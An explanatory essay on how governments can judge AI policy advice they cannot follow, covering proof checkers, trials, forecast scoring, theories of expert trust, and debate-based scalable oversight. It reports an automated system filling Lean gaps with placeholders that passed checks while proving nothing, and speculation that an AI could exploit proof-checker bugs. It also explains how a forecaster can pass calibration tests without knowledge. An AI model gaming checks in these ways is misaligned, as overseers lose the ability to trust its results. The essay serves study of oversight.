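# Checking AI policy recommendations when humans cannot evaluate the reasoning

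## What makes an AI policy recommendation hard to check

A policy recommendation is advice that a government do something, such as raise a tax, fund a training programme or change who qualifies for a benefit. Ministers have always taken advice from people who know more than they do, and they usually test it by asking a second economist or sending the memo back with questions. These tests depend on someone in government understanding the analysis. AI systems now produce economic and policy analysis faster than officials can read it, and sometimes in more depth than the officials' own experts can follow. When nobody in government understands the analysis, the government needs another way to decide whether to act on the advice.

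By late 2026 this was a practical matter in Washington. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, said that given a choice between 20 staff economists and current AI systems he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports two objections to his view. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said the job depends on reading the people in the room at the White House. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, said junior staff grow into the people who later run economic policy.

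Furman mostly kept to his position. *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) argues that about ten people plus AI could now do most of what the council, a kind of in-house think tank with about 35 staff, did when he ran it. He rated his own first job there, as a junior staffer under President Clinton, 95% replaceable. He considers the chair's job safer because it is mostly meetings, briefings and testimony. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, built AI tools at two federal offices and reached the opposite conclusion about staffing. He found that faster research raised the demand for it, and that the offices needed more economists.

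Sahm also argued in a Bloomberg column that the council's most important work is stopping bad ideas, and that AI models often fail to point them out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the column in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). Her example was a 1960s memo by the economist Kenneth Arrow, then on the council's staff, against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. In her experience, staff on loan from universities object more often because they have less to lose. This is one insider's testimony, and it gives no rate at which AI systems miss bad ideas. But it does identify a safeguard that is lost if the people who used to check the analysis leave when the AI arrives.

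### Four parts, which can fail separately

Suppose an AI system advises a national government to introduce wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and then take a lower-paid one part of the difference. At a rate of one half, someone whose pay fell from $1,000 to $800 a week would get $100 a week from the state. The AI system forecasts that the policy will raise the share of jobless people back in work within a year from 50% to 53%, using modelling that no official can follow. This hypothetical case is deliberately ordinary and involves no exotic technology or novel kind of policy. A judge must still decide whether to accept the recommendation. The judge could be a minister, a panel or a weaker AI model that the ministry trusts.

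The advice combines four kinds of claim. The first is factual, for instance that half of jobless people currently find work within a year and that many of them take a pay cut. The second is causal, that the top-up gets people back to work sooner by making a lower-paid job more attractive than further searching. The third is a forecast, the 53% figure. The fourth is a value judgement, that the extra jobs are worth the money and that a quick return to lower-paid work is good to encourage.

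An adviser can get some of these right and others wrong, and no one can tell from the result which. The table shows four ways the first year might go.

| What happens | Back in work without the scheme | Back in work with the scheme | How the advice holds up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes as advised | 50% | 53% | Facts, cause and forecast all right |
| The economy booms and the scheme does nothing | 53% | 53% | Forecast right, cause wrong |
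| A recession hits and the scheme works | 43% | 46% | Cause right, forecast wrong |
| The starting figure was out of date | 52% | 53% | Forecast right, starting fact wrong, effect a third of the promised size |

Once the scheme covers the whole country, the ministry observes only the third column. In three of the four cases that column shows 53%, and the adviser seems to have been right. In the recession the adviser seems to have been wrong, although the scheme put three more people in every hundred back to work, as promised. So a government that adopts the policy and waits to see whether the forecast comes true will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion about both the policy and the adviser.

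The causal claim can also fail in ways that a careful model of individual jobseekers would not capture. Employers who know about the top-up might offer lower wages and so keep some of the subsidy. Insured workers might also take jobs that other jobless people would otherwise have got, so total employment would barely change even though the insured did better.

Policy recommendations also depend on values, which no outcome can settle. Suppose 30 of the 53 people who find work take a pay cut and collect the top-up, including the three who would not have found work without the scheme. The other 27 would have found work anyway, so paying them looks wasteful if the aim is to raise employment, but not if the aim is to protect people from a sudden fall in income. Two officials could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the recommendation. An AI system's recommendation to introduce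 wage insurance therefore rests on a judgment about which aims matter, whether or not its analysis mentions it.

In the quarrel over the CEA, Furman's boldest claim concerns facts. He told Irwin that AI output with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable" and that worries about hallucination are outdated or come from incompetent use. This is his impression from heavy use, not a measured error rate, and even if he is right, facts are only one of the four parts. Bernstein was talking mostly about the last part. A president's staff, he wrote, want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and accurate facts about the report are not enough to answer that.

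### Three ways evaluation fails

An AI policy recommendation can be hard to check simply because it is long. A judge may be able to understand every page of an analysis and still not have time to read it. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman said he typed one sentence into a system he had built, taught a class and had lunch, and had a 90-page economics paper three hours after he started. Scott Wallsten, who hosted the conversation for the Technology Policy Institute, asked how Congress and the agencies can tell which studies to believe once each side can produce a plausible one overnight. Length is the mildest of these problems, since a judge can read a random sample of pages or hire more readers. It gets worse when the other side's AI has also produced 90 pages, and worse still if the mistake is on a page the sample missed.

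Lack of expertise is a much older problem. Most ministers cannot assess an econometric model, and they could not when humans wrote all of them. They usually ask someone who can, but then they must choose whom to trust. AI changes the supply of such experts more than it changes the problem itself. A council of ten people has fewer staff to catch an error than a council of 35, and if Sahm is right about where senior economists come from, it will also train fewer of the next generation. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, went further in what she called sci-fi speculation, imagining that the ageing experts retire, few young ones replace them, and AI systems become the source of the ideas. Mulligan's experience suggests the opposite, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

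Some AI work could be impossible for any human expert to follow, however much time and training they had. In policy advice, this problem is so far only anticipated. Furman describes the economics AI produces as competent and routine, less creative than the best humans' work, and economists can read it. He also observes that the definition of "routine" moves with each new model, so this may change. In mathematics, the problem has already appeared. OpenAI released 372 results on open problems on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction "alien craziness"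 and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

No human has understood these proofs yet, but mathematicians may well do so over the coming years. A finance ministry with a budget due in March is in much the same position whether the reasoning behind a recommendation is beyond human understanding or just not understood yet.

In the wage-insurance case, officials may be unable to follow the modelling because it runs to thousands of pages, because the ministry has no labour economist, or because no labour economist anywhere could make sense of it. The ministry would do well to find out which reason applies before doing anything else, since only the first two have ordinary remedies (more readers or an outside expert).

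### Mathematics has a checker

Mathematicians can nonetheless accept many of these proofs because a proof assistant called Lean can check them. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software mechanically tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. A reader has to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the checker, but does not have to follow the proof.

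The reasoning behind a conclusion can be extremely long. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, whose best-known consequence concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof he released is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no one will read from end to end. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bet the same day that the proof would stand, though he was not completely sure. He observed that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but none with them had. This comparison is informal, but it is very good evidence that a judge can rely on work without following it, provided the right sort of checker exists.

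Even here, the checker covers less than it first appears to. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42% of OpenAI's 372 results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so a certificate could be a perfect proof of a slightly different theorem. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a cruder failure, in which an automated system translating an earlier AI result into Lean filled gaps in the library with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Past flaws in Lean's core have also allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining bugs. He saw no sign of that happening, but wants them fixed urgently.

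Policy has no equivalent of Lean because its recommendations depend on assumptions that logic alone cannot verify. A proof checker could confirm that the wage-insurance model's 53% follows from its assumptions. It would also catch algebra errors and require the assumptions to be stated explicitly, which is why Park wants AI systems to put the claims a decision depends on into machine-checkable form. But one of those assumptions is about how a 50-year-old machinist responds to an extra $100 a week, and logic cannot determine that. Park concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or address the wrong objective. Formal proof can check the reasoning that connects the four parts of a recommendation, but it cannot fully check any of the parts.

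Empirical science falls somewhere in between. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and ranks the available checks, with proof assistants at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and the opinions of other models near the bottom. An AI system that proposes a chemical reaction can have a robot run it. Where no such test exists, the system often evaluates its own work, and one chemistry agent's developers reported that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Developers also publish less than a checker would need. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone reproduce a run. Those figures come mostly from machine-learning research,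 where such material is easy to publish. Government advice often draws on confidential data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be better documented.

### Four partial substitutes

Without a proof checker, a government must rely on weaker checks, four of which recur in the literature. It can try the policy on a small scale first, have other AI systems argue against the recommendation, score the adviser's past forecasts, or break the recommendation into smaller claims that people can judge. None of these requires anyone to follow the original modelling from start to finish.

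The small-scale version works best as a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the policy. Suppose the ministry takes 2,000 newly jobless people and flips a coin for each, so that about 1,000 can claim wage insurance and about 1,000 cannot. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the scheme. Booms and recessions affect both groups alike, so any later difference between them is due to either the scheme or luck. If 53% of the insured group and 50% of the others are back in work a year later, the estimated treatment effect (the change the policy caused) is three percentage points.

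Researchers often restate a treatment effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, so that they can compare effects on different outcomes. If each person scores 1 when in work and 0 when not, and half are in work, everyone is 0.5 from the average and the SD is 0.5. A gain of 0.03, or three percentage points, is then 0.06 SD, equivalent to six points on a school test with an SD of 100. An effect this small is hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group and a scheme that did nothing, chance alone would put the groups' employment rates two or more percentage points apart over a third of the time.

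Checking an adviser's track record, meaning its scored history on questions whose answers later became known, requires different tools. An adviser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events it gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration can be easy to achieve without being useful. If five of ten employment programmes turn out to work, an adviser who gave each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

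The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The adviser who always says 50% scores 0.25. A second adviser gives five of the programmes an 80% chance of working, and four of them work. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one works. This adviser is just as well calibrated but scores 0.16.

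The wage insurance forecast does not fit this scheme as it stands, because "re-employment will rise to 53%" is not a probability. The ministry would have to ask for something like the chance that at least 52% of jobless people are back in work within the first year. Even then, the outcome would not be known until a year after the decision, so the judge would have to consult a record based on other questions.

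## Theory: judging an expert whose reasoning one cannot follow

Deciding whether to trust an expert one cannot follow is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a case close to the ministry's. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own on the subject, or none she trusts, and must choose before she could become an expert herself. Goldman asks whether she can ever have good grounds for believing one over the other.

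Goldman thought a layperson can sometimes judge an expert whose reasoning she cannot follow. She needs only reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, and these may be easier to find than the expert's reasons themselves. He listed five sources of such evidence. The table applies them to the wage-insurance case and gives the nearest of the four checks for each.

| Source of evidence | What a minister could look at | Nearest check |
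| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | How well each AI adviser answers the other's objections | AI systems arguing against the recommendation, or breaking it into parts |
| Agreement of other experts | How many other models and economists expect the scheme to work | AI systems arguing against it, if they look for faults and find none |
| Appraisals by third parties | An outside evaluator's rating of the adviser | Scoring past forecasts, if the evaluator did so |
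| Interests and biases | Who built the adviser and what they stand to gain | None, though an opposing AI system could point out a bias |
| Track record | The adviser's earlier forecasts, and what happened when others took its advice | Scoring past forecasts, or a small-scale trial |

Arguments help the judge less than one might hope. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it and exoteric if a novice can. Breaking a recommendation into parts is meant to replace esoteric claims with exoteric ones, so that the judge can assess the argument directly. Where that fails, she can still compare how well two advisers answer each other's objections. If one rebuts every objection and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Language models make these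 exchanges even weaker evidence, because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds. The judge would still need to know whether the reply is correct, which she cannot check herself.

Interests are easier to look into. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A minister can use that finding without understanding pharmacology, and she could ask similar questions about an AI system's advice on taxing data centres. But if every adviser comes from a company that would pay the tax, comparing them will not expose the bias. Goldman says much the same about biases that a whole discipline shares.

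### When agreement adds nothing

A minister with one AI adviser will be tempted to consult several more and side with the majority. Goldman used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, to work out when this helps. Suppose she starts at even odds on the claim that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner. Model X endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. Its endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so she should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

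Model Y then endorses H too. Writing X and Y for the two endorsements, the strength of the combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first bracket is the 4 she already has. The second is how often Y agrees with X when X is right, divided by how often Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y is as accurate as X and works independently, the second bracket is 0.8/0.2, which is also 4, and the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y always copies X, it agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the second bracket is 1 and she stays at 80%. A model that adopted 40% of X's conclusions at random would also add nothing, because it would be no more likely to adopt the true ones.

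Different AI models are only partly independent, because they learn from much of the same public text, including the same economics journals, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Suppose X and Y are each right 80% of the time, but Y repeats 60% of X's mistakes and agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds that X is right by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises confidence in X's answer from 80% to 86%. The 60% is an illustration, and the real overlap has to be measured, but its effect grows quickly as more models are consulted. If ten independent models endorsed a scheme, the odds in its favour would be about a million to one, whereas ten copies of one model would still give 4 to 1. Two independent models that reject the scheme should therefore outweigh all ten copies.

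David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a developer tested several models and trained its own on the outputs of the most accurate, for instance, the copy's agreement would be some evidence that the original is reliable. But the minister would still learn little from counting how many models agree, and would learn more from the developer's test results.

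According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement can add support if that expert reached the conclusion from separate evidence, or checked the first expert's reasons for flaws and found none that hold up. The minister would therefore do better to give model Y another country's employment records, or to have it look for flaws in X's analysis, than to ask it the same question again.

### Records, and fields that have none

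Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice who knows nothing about the field can sometimes learn which past answers were right, because a statement that is esoteric (only experts can assess it) can become exoteric (novices can assess it too) with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, someone who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can see that it works again after the repair. Goldman added that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do. The untreated systems serve as a control group, so a randomised trial is a more careful version of the same test.

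He also observes that experts often pick the right answer from a huge number of possibilities, as a doctor does when choosing a medicine, so luck is unlikely to explain their success. Luck is harder to rule out in policy advice. An adviser who tossed a coin to predict whether each of five employment programmes would work would get all five right one time in 32.

In some fields, the answer may never become visible to outsiders. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts have no test of expertise in it and it has no links to another field where they do have one. Particle physics meets the first condition but not the second, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and aesthetics.

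On an island, one needs expertise to recognise expertise, so a person with badly flawed judgement will choose bad advisers, who will then confirm that judgement. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. Islands also lack what he calls a public licence, an uncontroversial way of ranking experts that opposing sides could use to settle a dispute. If economics were an island, a libertarian minister and a Marxist minister would each pick the AI adviser whose reasoning seemed soundest to them, and neither could show the other that they had picked wrongly.

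Nguyen does not think people on islands are helpless, because most of them know something. He gives the example of a student whose academic adviser keeps raising arguments that the student, on reflection, recognises as better than his own. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser is the greater expert. A ministry could learn to trust an AI system in this way if it had a few labour economists, but not if it had none. This is a reason to keep some of them on even if the AI system does most of the analysis.

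Public health seems the field least isolated from outside checks. Outsiders can count infections and deaths, a vaccine trial compares two groups in terms anyone can understand, and the field has close links to clinical medicine. The tests are weaker for measures that cover a whole country at once, such as closing all schools, because nobody sees what would have happened without them.

Nguyen suggests that macroeconomics might be an island and that high finance came close to being one before the mortgage crash, but elsewhere he lists economics with medicine as open to some testing by outsiders. Both can be right, because some parts of economics are easier to test than others. Outsiders can judge a trial of wage insurance by counting how many people have jobs at the end. But when a central bank raises interest rates, it does so once, in one economy, while much else is changing. Anyone can score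 the inflation forecast that came with the decision, but an accurate forecast does not establish that the rate rise brought inflation down.

Constitutional design is probably the closest of the three to an island. There are only about 200 countries to learn from, the effects of an electoral system or a second chamber can take decades to appear, and people disagree about what counts as success. Outsiders can tell that a constitution has failed when it ends in civil war, but that does not help them choose between two that would probably both avoid one.

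If Nguyen is right about morality, the value judgement in any policy recommendation is on an island too, however testable the other parts are.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A good record can mislead even when outcomes are visible. Since 1998, economists have proved theorems about a forecaster who knows only how the tester will judge him. Suppose he announces each month the probability that unemployment will rise, and the tester compares his forecasts with what happens.

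*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a very weak test, which requires only that the expert's average forecast come close to the share of months in which unemployment rose. The expert can pass by forecasting 50% in the first month, then 100% whenever the sum of his forecasts is below the number of rises so far and 0% whenever it is above. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 100 months his average is within half a percentage point of the actual share, whatever the economy did.

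Calibration is a harder test because the expert's forecasts must match the outcomes at each probability he states, not only on average. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can also pass this test by choosing some of his forecasts at random according to a suitable rule. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) shows that N³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of 1/N. An error of one tenth therefore takes at most 1,000 periods, which is under three years of daily weather forecasts but 250 years of quarterly growth forecasts.

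A cleverer test does not solve the problem. Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a broad class of tests that reach a verdict in finite time, and Olszewski and Sandroni then proved a more general version. If a test passes a true expert at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, no matter what happens. The theorem has conditions:

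- The test is fair to a true expert whatever the truth turns out to be. The tester assumes nothing in advance about how unemployment behaves.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts the expert actually made, and not on what he would have predicted had events gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several.
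- He faces the test alone and may randomise.

The proof treats the situation as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Nature chooses the outcomes, possibly at random, and the forecaster wins if he passes the test. If he knew the odds Nature was using, he could announce them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test is fair to true experts. He therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. Under von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, as Hart (2015) explains it, a player who has a reply worth at least some amount to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single strategy that guarantees that amount against all of them. Most of the technical work goes into showing that the theorem applies to a game with infinitely many possible forecasts. The forecaster's strategy may involve randomising, and he can work it out from the test alone. An ignorant forecaster can therefore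 pass the test, and the proof depends on the test being fair to true experts.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives a simple example of such a strategy. The tester sets a benchmark forecast and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than the benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rises and falls over ten months. The charlatan picks one at random, declares it impossible, and spreads the probability the benchmark gave it over all the others, in proportion to their benchmark probabilities. His forecast now gives every other sequence a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does, so he fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

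A ministry could try to screen out the charlatan with a pass mark. If it required a Brier score of 0.20 or lower, it would turn away an adviser who always says 50%. But if the events were as unpredictable as coin tosses, a perfect expert would also say 50% and fail. The pass mark therefore excludes the charlatan only by being unfair to experts in unpredictable fields. That may well be acceptable, since a ministry has little use for an adviser who correctly reports that nothing can be predicted.

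The theorems describe a worst case and do not show that real AI advisers are charlatans. Still, they require only that the forecaster knows the test, and this condition is easy to meet when developers can train a model on the published scoring rule. Nobody has to intend deception, because training on a score favours whatever raises it. A ministry therefore learns little from hearing that an AI system is "well calibrated".

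### Why a rival helps

Comparing forecasters can expose a charlatan who would pass a calibration test alone. Suppose one of two coins is chosen at random each month and tossed. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A charlatan who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because heads come up half the time overall. But when a rival who can see which coin is in play says 90%, heads come up about nine times in ten, while the charlatan still says 50%.

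Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test they call cross-calibration. The tester collects the periods in which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%, and checks how often unemployment rose in them. The long-run frequency cannot be both 40% and 30%, so if the forecasters keep disagreeing in this way, at least one must fail. A true expert passes with certainty in the long run, whatever the rivals do. A false expert tested beside a true one fails for all but a small set of possible truths, where "small" is a topological term and does not mean improbable. When no true expert is present, a stricter version of the test almost always fails at least one of two false experts, but it also fails some true experts.

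Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), proved that if one of two forecasters is informed, a simple test can identify which, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The tester compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the coin example, suppose the side the rival favours comes up in nine of ten months. Each success multiplies the evidence for the rival by 0.9/0.5 and the one failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, so the rival's forecasts made the ten results about 40 times as probable as the charlatan's did. When the charlatan is tested alone, his 50% forecast is correct, because a random choice between the two coins is equivalent to one fair coin. Comparison exposes him because the rival knows which coin is in play and can make a better forecast.

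For a government this is mostly good news, because it can run several AI advisers on the same questions at little cost. But the method works only when the advisers disagree. Two models trained on similar data may give nearly the same forecasts, and then cross-calibration is just ordinary calibration. The method can also take a long time. Suppose one adviser said 40% and another said 30% in each of 400 months. The expected number of rises would be 160 if the first were right and 120 if the second were, and chance moves such counts by around ten either way, so the ministry could tell the advisers apart with some confidence, but only after 33 years. Asking hundreds of questions at once would shorten the wait, provided they are similar enough to the question the ministry has to decide and their answers do not all depend on the same few events.

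A tester can also avoid the theorem's result by relaxing its other conditions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that is fair to true experts and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. Such tests require the expert to provide a whole theory at the start, including predictions such as "if unemployment rises next month, there is a 60% chance it will rise the month after". A human adviser could hardly write out a forecast for every possible course of events, but a tester could ask a frozen copy of an AI model for forecasts under as many hypothetical histories as she liked. In this respect, an AI adviser may be easier to test.

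The tester can also assume something about how the world works. Pomatto showed which sets of assumptions allow a meaningful test, and that the best test then compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who knows only those assumptions. Such a test may reject a forecaster whose view is correct but lies outside the assumptions.

### Whether citizens are owed reasons

Suppose the ministry does all this well, its AI adviser has beaten its rivals for years, and wage insurance works as the adviser forecast. *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, offers an objection that would still apply. Algocracy is rule by algorithm, and Danaher's concern is that public decisions will come to depend on systems too opaque for people to understand or take part in. In his view, a government owes its citizens reasons they can assess, even when its policies get good results. A taxpayer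 might ask why she is paying top-ups to people who would have found work anyway. If the ministry can answer only that a reliable system recommended the policy, she has no reasoning to assess or dispute.

The best reply is that people already live under expert decisions they cannot follow. Few people could assess the rules for certifying an aircraft or the chemistry behind a drug's approval. Nguyen says he can barely understand an aeronautical engineer's statements but trusts the discipline because planes rarely crash. If such decisions are illegitimate, much of modern government is too, and AI did not introduce the problem.

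This reply seems largely right for facts, causes and forecasts because, in Goldman's terms, the passenger has good reasons to trust the engineer even though she lacks the engineer's own reasons. A published trial result or a comparative forecasting record could give citizens similar reasons to trust an AI adviser, since they can assess either one. The reply is weaker in fields like constitutional design, which have no equivalent of planes landing safely. It may also overstate how content people are to rely on experts now. Thomas and Buckmaster, in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian Parliament, observe that policymakers have come to rely more on experts while the public questions expert claims more than ever.

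The reply does not cover the value judgement. Passengers can defer to engineers because both agree that planes should stay in the air, but citizens disagree about how much to spend protecting people from a fall in income, and an adviser's forecasting record has no bearing on that question. The taxpayer is entitled to hear why the government thinks the top-ups are worth her money, and a minister can explain that without having followed any of the modelling.

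## Theory: letting a weak judge settle a hard question by debate and decomposition

A good record is a reason to trust an adviser, but it does not show that any particular recommendation is sound. Decomposition is a way to examine the recommendation itself by breaking it into claims that a novice can check. It is central to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a judge supervise AI systems more capable than the judge.

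To check the claim that wage insurance will raise the share of jobless people back in work within a year from 50% to 53%, the ministry asks its AI adviser for subclaims that together imply it. The adviser might list that half of jobless people now find work within a year, that the top-up brings people back sooner, that employers will not cut wages in response, and that insured workers will not simply take jobs from others. Each is still too hard for a minister to judge, so the adviser splits it again. It could split "Employers will not cut wages" into claims about how many applicants would be insured, whether employers could tell which ones, and what happened to wage offers under similar schemes.

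The splitting produces a tree with the original claim at the root. The leaves are claims small enough to check directly, such as that a certain table in the labour force survey contains a certain number. A claim holds if everything under it holds, so the judge can check the leaves and work back up to the root.

### Fifty small judgements

Suppose the finished tree has 50 leaves and the conclusion needs all of them. A judge who gets each leaf right 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 50 right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% per leaf, the figure falls to 8%. To get all 50 right nine times in ten, she would have to be right on 99.8% of leaves. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a tree that splits three ways at each of four levels, giving 121 claims in all. Keeping the overall error to 1% then allows an error rate of about one in 12,000 per claim.

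The judge's errors mostly lead her to reject good advice. If all 50 leaves are true, the 99% judge still rejects at least one, and therefore the whole report, 39% of the time. If one leaf is false, she accepts the report only if she misses that leaf and passes the other 49, which happens 0.6% of the time. The 95% judge would accept even fewer false reports, but she would reject 92% of the sound ones. Each extra check can catch a false claim but can also reject a true one, a trade-off that *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses in general.

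Splitting can still help, because small claims are easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Under their assumptions about how demanding each task is, five small randomised checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. Experiments are needed to test whether the leaves of real arguments are that much easier for people to judge.

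The ministry could also assign more reviewers to each leaf. If three reviewers who are each right 95% of the time vote on every leaf, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the chance of getting all 50 leaves right rises from 8% to about 70%. Five reviewers per leaf would raise it to 94% but would require 250 judgements. Voting only helps with mistakes that reviewers make independently. If all five learned the same wrong rule about seasonal adjustment, they will all pass a leaf that relies on it.

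### Letting an opponent choose the leaf

Debate avoids most of this work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Each time the adviser splits a claim, the opponent names the part it considers false, and the debate continues on that part alone. If every split is in two, six choices are enough to get from the root to one of the 50 leaves. The judge rules only on that leaf, so a judge who is 95% accurate on each leaf is now 95% accurate on the whole question.

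This works because a false claim cannot follow from parts that are all true. If the adviser's conclusion is false, at least one part of the first split is false, at least one part of that part is false, and so on. An opponent who always picks a false part eventually reaches a false leaf and wins. If the conclusion is true, an honest adviser can offer true parts every time, so the opponent never reaches a false leaf.

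Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose the adviser says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge could not count them herself. But the adviser must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if those two figures add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong. The opponent identifies a wrong one, the adviser splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number.

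The method also suits comparisons. If the adviser says wage insurance is the best use of the money, the opponent only has to name one better use, provided the judge can compare two policies.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how far debate extends what a judge can settle. A judge who checks a written argument from one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes can be very hard, but checking a finished one is easy. With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists generally think it is far larger. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, which has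 no obvious short proof because a good move has to be good against every reply.

In symbols, the adviser wins on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

where H is the judge's verdict. In words, there is an opening argument such that, whatever the opponent objects, there is a reply such that, whatever the opponent objects next, and so on, the judge ends up saying yes. One adviser alone gives only the first "there is". Each further turn adds another layer, and a number of turns that grows moderately with the length of the question is enough for all of PSPACE.

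The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges a short final step. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". Their hope for debate in practice depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think experiments can test.

Lying is harder for a debater who has to commit to one story. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it did not. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, describes rules with the same purpose.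 The opponent may ask a saved copy of the adviser what an earlier statement meant, and the copy has no information about which answer would now be convenient. The opponent may also argue that the parts listed in a split do not add up to the claim.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate a judge can get away with reading. They define the debate query complexity of a problem f, or DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that she must inspect to decide it correctly. Their main theorem is

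PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a crib sheet of moderate size, prepared in advance for questions of each length. So the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those a judge can settle by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n.

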